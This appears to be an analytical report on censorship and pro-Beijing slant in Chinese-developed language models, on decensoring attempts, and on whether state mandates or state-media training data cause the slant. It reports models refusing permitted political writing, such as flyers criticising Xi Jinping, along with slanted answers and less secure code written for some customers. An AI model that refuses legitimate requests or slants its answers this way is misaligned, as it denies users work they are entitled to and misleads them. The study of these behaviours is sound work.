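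The rise in Arete's fact score doesn't necessarily mean that it reports many more facts, because a single contradicted fact reduces an answer's score to zero. Suppose an answer states three facts and denies a fourth. If the altered model states the same three and says nothing about the fourth, the score rises from 0 to 4 even though the answer contains no new facts.

This effect could be large. If all the answers with official framing scored zero before the change, the other 78 percent must have averaged about 2.97, almost exactly Arete's overall score afterwards. But some of the officially framed answers stated the facts and then endorsed the government, so they would have scored above zero, and the effect explains only part of the rise. Publishing the number of facts stated, missed and contradicted would show how much of the rise it explains.

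### Resistance in one cluster of questions

The hobbyist's attempt to train the censorship out of Qwen3.8-27B mostly failed. The model passed 10 of 18 questions on censored subjects before the training and 12 after it. Ten questions, including four neutral ones outside that set, failed both times, and most of the ten concerned June 1989. The model gave the same warning about "potentially illegal information" word for word before and after. The previous generation of Qwen had passed 18 of 18 after training on the same data.

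Alibaba may have trained the newer model to refuse questions about 1989 more firmly than questions about other subjects, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one training run and few questions. Interpretic altered the same Qwen model and reported only four censored answers out of 113, so the refusals do not seem to resist every method. It would still be useful to know whether any of those four were about 1989.

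### Did removing censorship also fix the code?

Hirundo also tested whether political training affects the security of Qwen's code. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-Coder repeatedly built the same web service, with only the named customer changed. Attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group leaked private data more often than apps for a neutral customer.

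After Hirundo altered the model, neither of these gaps was statistically significant, nor was a third gap that had appeared when the prompt asked for secure code. Some gap may remain, because with 190 apps for each customer, a difference of about nine percentage points between the two contractors would not be significant, and the original difference was only 11 points. In another comparison, the altered model's apps for the US contractor remained significantly less secure than those for a neutral customer.

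Luria says the experiment proves the weakness is in the weights. But Hirundo ran the model itself, so the gap before retraining could not have come from a filter on Alibaba's servers. The retraining was meant to test whether political training causes the gap, but retraining can change many things at once. A better experiment would include a third model with the same amount of retraining on an unrelated behaviour. If its gaps also shrank, political training would be a less likely cause.

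### What other models inherit from Qwen

Most models that others build on Qwen have purposes other than removing censorship. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, cite an Alibaba figure of more than 100,000 derivative models and argue that research on China's influence abroad should include them. In the first half of 2025, 39 percent of all new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Qwen, according to *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Fine-tuning means further training for a particular purpose, such as legal work or better Japanese.

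Whether official positions survive further training depends on the model. Willison (2024) drew attention to tests by Leonard Lin, who found little censorship left in some fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2. Two years later, Ozerov tested versions of Qwen trained specifically to reduce its pro-China lean. Some leaned less and endorsed official positions less often, but the original lean "can still creep out".

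The largest set of figures comes from Hirundo's *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), which tested decision models, small models that decide what a larger AI system may answer, search or do. Hirundo wrote 496 pairs of requests, one about China and the other about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. It measured, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much more strongly a model favoured restricting the China request, then applied its own patch to the Qwen part of each model.

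| Vendor and decision model | Gap before | Gap after | Qwen model underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Labs, joey-1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | Qwen3.5-2B |
| StartLux Labs, smallest model | 11.0 | 2.2 | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Cloudflare, clef | 10.1 | 4.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Perplexity, pplx-decider-v1.2 | 16.0 | 4.8 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| vLLM Semantic Router, d3 | 23.1 | 9.7 | Qwen3.8-27B |

In November 2026, Perplexity was offering a model that treated requests about China more restrictively than other requests, even though the company had decensored R1 the year before. Evidently, a company that knows about the problem can still inherit it from a new base model.

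Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen rather than to the vendors' own data. The patch supports this, since changing the Qwen part reduced the gap in all 17 models. But two models in the table are built on Qwen3.5-2B and have gaps of 1.3 and 11.0, so the vendors' training or settings must also reduce the bias in some models or increase it in others.

These models also inherit a tendency to block sensitive questions, such as those about Tibet, rather than to repeat the party line. Some of the gap may be unrelated to Chinese training, because Google's decision model had a gap of 5.1 points, although OpenAI's had almost none.

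### How deep does the censorship go?

One reading of these results is that the models still have the knowledge that censorship hides, and that a modest amount of further training removes the censorship. The honesty training described above supports this reading, since it brought back many facts without using any material on sensitive subjects. The large drops that the makers report also support it.

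The other reading is that only the refusals are superficial. A developer can train refusals in or out with examples, but framing may come from the much larger body of text that a model first learned from. Waight (2026) presents evidence that state-controlled media already influence language models through their training data. If a model learned its account of Xinjiang from those media, removing its refusals would only make it repeat that account more freely.

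Interpretic's result could fit either reading, depending on its judge. If the judge recognised only 44 percent of slanted answers, as Claude Opus did in the photograph audit, the four flagged answers would suggest about nine slanted ones in 113, which is still a large improvement. For there to have been 40 slanted answers, the judge would have had to miss about nine in ten. That is unlikely if it checked for framing, but quite possible if it mainly checked for refusals.

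The Arete result is stronger evidence against the second reading, because Nous measured framing directly and it nearly disappeared. Correcting for a recall of 44 percent would raise the final rate only to about 2 percent. However, the training may have removed the open endorsements that a judge can quote and left subtler slant, such as leaving out certain facts. Nous's prompts also came from English-language sources, and official framing is usually more common in Chinese.

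Arete is also a poor test of whether the knowledge was intact. Nous used Inkling, an American model, as Arete's teacher, so Arete could have learned some of its facts from Inkling. Interpretic's weight edit might be a better test, but Interpretic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell what information went into the edit.

On balance, the view that censorship is a thin layer fits the results on refusals and open endorsement well, at least for the kinds of question the makers tested. But results from Ozerov's fine-tuned models and Hirundo's decision models suggest that some of the original behaviour returns or survives in other settings. Decensoring can be a thin layer too, if rounding R1-1776-70B's parameters is enough to undo it.

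A maker could narrow the uncertainty by publishing the labels for each question before and after the change. If 80 of 100 former refusals became plain answers and 20 became state-aligned ones, the refusals would have masked some state-aligned framing, which a single total for "censored" answers can't show. Human raters would also have to read the answers that the judge passed, preferably in both languages.

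### Does decensoring replace one slant with another?

A critic could object that these companies are replacing Beijing's politics with their own. Nous says it wants to "reinforce Western values", and the name of Hirundo's product suggests a similar aim. Nous argues that different laboratories should build models that reflect their own worldviews, so that AI systems are less likely to all share the same bias. A buyer who wants a neutral model might still object to the new slant.

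Qwen could also pick up an American teacher model's assumptions. Aleph Alpha believes that an Nvidia model learned the party line in the same way, from a few thousand examples written by Chinese-developed models.

Most of the published tests can't detect bias against China. The Arete rubric penalises an answer for adopting the Chinese state's account, but not for unfairness towards China. A model that stated the required facts and then condemned China in every answer would get a perfect score. Ozerov's scale has a similar problem if a reader treats it as a measure of accuracy, because −1 means "least pro-China" rather than neutral.

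Hirundo's matched pairs come closer, because they can show a bias in either direction. After the patch, one small model, d3-mini, blocked only the request that wasn't about China in 30 pairs, up from six. Across its models, Hirundo found 303 new cases of this kind. In 298 of them, the original model had blocked both requests, and the patch unblocked only the one about China. On average, the patched models still restricted requests about China slightly more, so the bias had shrunk but not reversed. The test only measures whether a model restricts a request, so it would not detect a slanted answer.

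An auditor could test the answers themselves with false claims, some that favour the Chinese government and some that count against it. One of the first kind might be that nobody died in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989. One of the second might be that Chinese law bans all religion, when the state recognises five. The invented results below show how the two outcomes would differ.

| Model | Corrects false claims that flatter Beijing | Corrects false claims that discredit Beijing |
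|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 90% |
| Altered, with the slant removed | 90% | 90% |
| Altered, with the slant replaced | 90% | 50% |

An auditor who used only the first kind of claim would give both altered models the same score. All ten of NewsGuard's claims were of that kind.

The auditor should also compare the model's answers about other governments before and after decensoring. If the decensored version became more critical of Chinese surveillance but more forgiving of American surveillance, the training would have shifted the model's political slant rather than removed it.

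Grok 4.7, the judge that scored Arete, appears to be the least pro-China model in Ozerov's list. If Grok shares the slant that an altered model has acquired, it may score that slant as neutral. The auditor should therefore add judges from other developers and human raters who disagree with one another about China.

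## How much of the slant comes from a state mandate and how much from training data?

Decensoring a model shows that its answers can change, but not why the original model answered as it did. Refusals in Chinese-developed models probably come mostly from post-training or filters, because American models rarely refuse the same questions. State-aligned framing seems to come partly from the training text as well, because American models, which no Chinese regulator supervises, also describe Chinese institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese.

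### Four explanations and their predictions

A Chinese-developed model might favour the government because its developer trained it to satisfy regulators, or because it learned from text that the state had already written or censored. The developer might also have avoided controversy for its own reasons, or the model might simply be too weak to answer well. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

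| Explanation | Language of the question | Topics affected | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training to satisfy regulators | Possibly all, but stronger in Chinese if the official tests are in Chinese | Subjects that Beijing restricts | Chinese-developed |
| Training text that the state controls | Stronger in Chinese, especially in the simplified characters used on the mainland | Subjects that state media promote or censors delete | All that learned from Chinese text |
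| Developer's own caution | Little difference | Leaders and disputes that could cause trouble anywhere | Any |
| Lower capability | Worse in the model's weaker language | Obscure subjects, political or not | Weaker models |

The two explanations overlap. Chinese rules cover training data as well as answers, so a mandate can affect a model through its data. Pan and Xu cite the internet regulator's account of a 2025 campaign during which Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. The mandate can also make companies cautious. The law names no forbidden events, so a company may avoid more than officials would have demanded.

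### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the most thorough case for training data as a source of the slant. The study began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

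The researchers then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for pages that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64 percent) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

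When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way as they had searched for the matches, the matches outnumbered it by 12 to 1. The ratio is about 41 to 1 if the matches are compared only with pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site, but that comparison leaves out Wikipedia text copied to other sites.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised state media. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state media from other Chinese web text, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. The models completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often, although those phrases were easier to predict.

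To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. Different copies received up to 64,000 documents of scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or general Chinese web text without the known state material. Every copy then went through the same ordinary instruction training in English.

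GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version trained without the extra Chinese text. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

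The experiment shows that state media can slant a model without anyone training it to censor, and that the slant can survive ordinary post-training. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The state articles came last in Llama's training, and later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones. The 80 percent figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was.

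### American models asked in Chinese

If training text matters, a model should favour the Chinese government more when it answers in Chinese. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance.

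The researchers repeated the test on more models, using language models as judges. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 69 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Questions written by real users gave a similar result.

The larger model in each family had the larger language gap, which is hard to explain by lower capability. Newer Qwen models also produce more state-aligned framing than older ones. Lower capability explains random factual errors better than it explains either pattern.

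Even without state control, ordinary Chinese writers might be more favourable to China than English-language writers. The Llama experiment partly answers this objection, because scripted news had a stronger effect than general Chinese web text. Further support comes from a comparison of 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its main language's speakers. The researchers used this threshold so that one state's media would dominate text in that language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to favour the government more in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

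These results don't rule out a large additional effect from Chinese developers. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the questions. Comparing a model only with itself in another language would miss this difference.

### Ranking models and languages on one scale

The project's website updates the language test with nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. According to *Model Audit*, all nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap (its Chinese answers scored 0.59, where 0.5 means no difference). Its English answers were already strongly favourable, and used the official term "whole-process people's democracy" for China's political system.

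*Cross-Model Audit* therefore ranks all nine models in both languages together. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method for turning the results of paired contests into a single ranking. Each contestant is one model answering in one language, which gives 18 contestants. A contestant wins when a judge finds its answer more favourable to the country in question. The method gives each contestant a strength, *s*, and assumes that

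*probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))*

Suppose Model 1's Chinese answers beat its English answers 75 percent of the time, or three wins for every loss. If the English answers have a strength of 1, the Chinese answers have a strength of 3. Model 2's Chinese answers beat Model 1's Chinese answers 80 percent of the time, or four wins for every loss, so they have a strength of 12. They beat Model 2's English answers only 60 percent of the time, or 1.5 wins for every loss, so those English answers have a strength of 8.

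| Contestant | Strength | Chance of beating Model 1 in English |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 in English | 1 | – |
| Model 1 in Chinese | 3 | 75% |
| Model 2 in English | 8 | 89% |
| Model 2 in Chinese | 12 | 92% |

Model 2 has the smaller language gap, yet its English answers are more favourable than Model 1's Chinese ones. The real audit found the same kind of pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model, which means it would win about 98 percent of contests against that model. As with the Llama experiment, the odds measure how consistently a model's answers win, so a model that was only slightly more favourable every time could also have very high odds.

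The contests covered 828 questions about six countries. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, which was also one of the nine models ranked. The audit compared each model directly with only two others in each language, so it covered 9 of the 36 possible pairs and inferred the rest. The inference works well if all the answers fit on one scale, but less well if one model's answers favour China's leaders and another's favour its institutions.

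The audit also dropped any question that a model had refused in either language, which removed 22.5 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions. The ranking therefore measures slant in the answers a model gives and is a poor measure of refusals.

### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

English and Chinese differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in the sources a model learned from, so comparing answers in the two languages doesn't isolate the effect of training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing the same Chinese sentences in simplified and traditional characters. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones, so simplified text is more likely to have passed through mainland censorship.

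The researchers asked seven Western models to "tell me about" more than 1,000 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and imprisoned dissidents. They also used 491 harmless nouns as controls. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in traditional Chinese described oppression, surveillance and genocide.

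The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. It also correctly sorted 91 percent of a separate set of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. For four of the seven models (GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2), it labelled significantly more answers in simplified Chinese than in traditional Chinese as censored. Llama 3.2 also had a significant difference on the harmless nouns, so its result may have nothing to do with censorship. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled almost no simplified answers as censored but many traditional ones.

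Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but they counted a significant difference in refusals in either direction as evidence. In total, the models refused prompts in traditional Chinese more often than those in simplified Chinese (9,835 versus 7,850 refusals), the opposite of what one would most simply expect from training on censored text. The results support an effect in some models, and the example about the Uyghurs shows how large it can be in a single answer.

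In the Taiwan AI Labs comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, the number of flagged answers depended more on the script than on the developer, but the vocabulary differed more between developers. In simplified Chinese, Huang and colleagues found that R1 introduced 13 high-level official terms that were not in the questions, while o3-mini-high added two lower-level official phrases.

### A Taiwan test with the opposite result

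*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that several Chinese-developed models did worse in English than in Chinese on questions about Taiwan. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions, such as whether Taiwan is a country, in English and traditional Chinese. To pass, an answer had to avoid evasion and Beijing's standard claims, and acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan). An answer that explained both sides' claims without endorsing either could fail, so the test partly measures agreement with Taipei.

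| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have deliberately trained their models to spread official positions to foreign readers, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The evidence is weak, since only DeepSeek Chat showed a statistically significant gap between Chinese and English (p = 0.046), and that result depends on four questions the model passed in Chinese but failed in English. An exact version of the same test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.125. The paper's claim that 15 of 17 models were biased by language also conflicts with its own results, in which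 five models were fully consistent.

A simpler explanation is that the questions were written in traditional characters, which may lead a model to draw on Taiwanese sources. Those sources would improve its Chinese answers even if no one planned to influence English speakers. Asking the same questions in simplified Chinese would test this.

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 scored worse in Chinese, which fits the training-data explanation better, although neither gap was significant. Ko also points to a source of official wording outside Chinese media. An international standard for place names lists Taiwan as a "Province of China", and many airline and shopping sites copy that label. No one has measured how much this affects models.

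### Chinese positions on other countries

CEIAS argues that Chinese regulation explains why official positions appear in answers about other countries. In April 2026, it asked four Chinese-developed models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, covering subjects from food to political opposition. Claude scored how far each answer moved from the country in question to China. On the ten most affected topics, the share of answers with substantial Chinese content rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin:

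| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

A company could easily produce this behaviour by training its model to recognise forbidden topics. If the model learns to give an official statement whenever a question mentions political opposition, it may do the same when asked about political opposition in Kenya. Lower capability is an unlikely cause, because the same models answered questions about food and geography normally, except when the questions were about Taiwan.

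Training text could still supply the wording. Chinese diplomats regularly publish statements about cooperation with other countries, and one of Kimi's answers about Australia closely resembles them. CEIAS tested no models from outside China. If GPT or Claude gave similar answers in Mandarin, training text would be a likely cause, but if they discussed Kenya normally, the likely cause would be how the Chinese developers trained their models. CEIAS also sent its questions through OpenRouter, which passes them to different hosts, and some hosts may have added their own instructions.

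### Caution without a Chinese mandate

Models from companies outside Beijing's control also refuse to criticise Chinese leaders. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board asked ten models, nearly all of them American, to write political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent about freer ones, even though the requests came from Australia.

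Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and agreed to all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five about Xi, and in one case warned that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for political material about any country.

Claude refused flyers about Xi, but it also refused flyers about the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king, which suggests a general caution about places where criticism is illegal. An auditor who saw only the refusals about Xi might mistake them for Chinese censorship. The same caution could explain some refusals by Chinese-developed models, but it is a poor explanation for unprompted praise of the Communist Party.

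### Is the gap between developers larger than the gap between languages?

Pan and Xu argue that training data cannot be the whole explanation. If models learned censorship from Chinese text, they should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. The models did, but the difference within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese-developed and other models. Pan and Xu also point out that the difference between Chinese-developed and other models shrank on less sensitive questions.

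However, the gap between languages captures only part of the effect of training data. Suppose Chinese text in its training data leads an American model to give slanted answers to 5 percent of questions in Chinese and none in English. A Chinese-developed model trained on much more of this text might do so for 20 percent in Chinese and 15 percent in English. The gap between languages would then be 5 points for both models, and the gap between developers would be 15 points in both languages, even though neither company trained its model to censor. This is plausible because the scripted Chinese articles in the Llama experiment also affected the model's English answers.

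The topic comparison has a similar weakness. State media write most about the leaders and institutions that the rules protect, so training data and a mandate would each produce more slant on political subjects.

Later studies also found a larger role for language. Yang and colleagues found the two effects similar in size for state-aligned framing, and which one was larger depended on the judge.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found that the slant of models' writing differed slightly more between languages than between developers' countries. They gave four models 36,000 writing tasks each, such as a letter or a report outline, on 60 political issues concerning the United States or China. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative about its issue. They compared the mixes of labels using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two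 mixes are identical and rises as they differ more. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between developers' countries.

GPT-4o-mini was positive in 31 percent of its Chinese texts on China-related issues, about twice DeepSeek-V3's 16 percent in English. The table averages the two models from each country and adds the results from the photograph audit:

| What the study counted | Non-Chinese models, English | Non-Chinese models, Chinese | Chinese-developed models, English | Chinese-developed models, Chinese |
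|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive texts on China-related issues (Lim and Röttger) | 11.6% | 26.7% | 14.5% | 38.5% |
| Refusals on the same issues (Lim and Röttger) | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| State-aligned framing (Yang and colleagues) | 1.6% | 6.4% | 7.1% | 18.7% |

The share of positive texts (first row) is about 27 points higher for Chinese-developed models in Chinese than for non-Chinese models in English. About 15 of those points appear when non-Chinese models switch to Chinese, so more than half of the difference can arise without a Chinese mandate. For state-aligned framing, about 28 percent of the difference appears with the same switch. Refusals do not rise with it.

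These shares don't estimate how much training data contributes overall. Chinese-developed models probably learned from more Chinese text, so the data could also explain part of what remains. Many of the issues in Lim and Röttger's study, such as young people's changing work culture, are not heavily censored, so the shares would understate how much a mandate matters on subjects like Tiananmen.

Considering refusals and framing separately resolves much of the disagreement with Pan and Xu. Training on newspapers can lead a model to praise the government, but newspapers contain few examples of an AI assistant apologising that it cannot answer. Refusals are therefore clearer evidence of post-training or a filter than framing is.

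A strong effect in one language does not show which stage of training caused it. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had models rate how acceptable people's conduct was in short scenarios. It found that DeepSeek differed most from Western models when the scenarios were about institutions and presented in Mandarin. In English, the difference was about ten times smaller. The study interprets this as political moderation, but a model that learned about Chinese institutions mainly from Chinese state media could give the same results.

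### What audits can show about a mandate

An audit can get closer to the cause of the slant by comparing models that share the same pretraining. The comparison of DeepSeek-R1-70B with the original Llama suggested that the refusals came from DeepSeek's further training. Where a developer publishes a model both before and after post-training, an auditor could compare the two versions' framing in the same way. If the slant is present before post-training, the pretraining text is the more likely source.

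Even then, the auditor would know which stage caused the behaviour but not why the company trained the model that way. The company might have followed an official instruction, guessed what officials wanted or copied another company's data.

Timing could help separate the effect of a state mandate from that of training data, but Pan and Xu had only one Chinese-developed model from before the *Interim Measures* took effect. A stronger study would compare several companies' models shortly before and after a new rule, with foreign models as controls. But companies may prepare for rules in advance, and China censored its internet long before it regulated chatbots.

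Another option is to compare products for different markets, since the *Measures* exempt services that are not offered to the public in mainland China. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found a divide between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at international users. If one company's domestic model were more censored than its export model despite the same initial training, a mandate or a difference in customers would be a plausible cause.

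Documents can provide more direct evidence. In its account of the 2025 campaign, the regulator says that companies including 360 improved their models' ability to block politically sensitive content. The regulator has an interest in reporting success and doesn't say how many answers changed, but its account connects official pressure to changes at named companies, which a refusal rate alone cannot do. Pan and Xu accept this limit. They describe their study as observational and say it does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.
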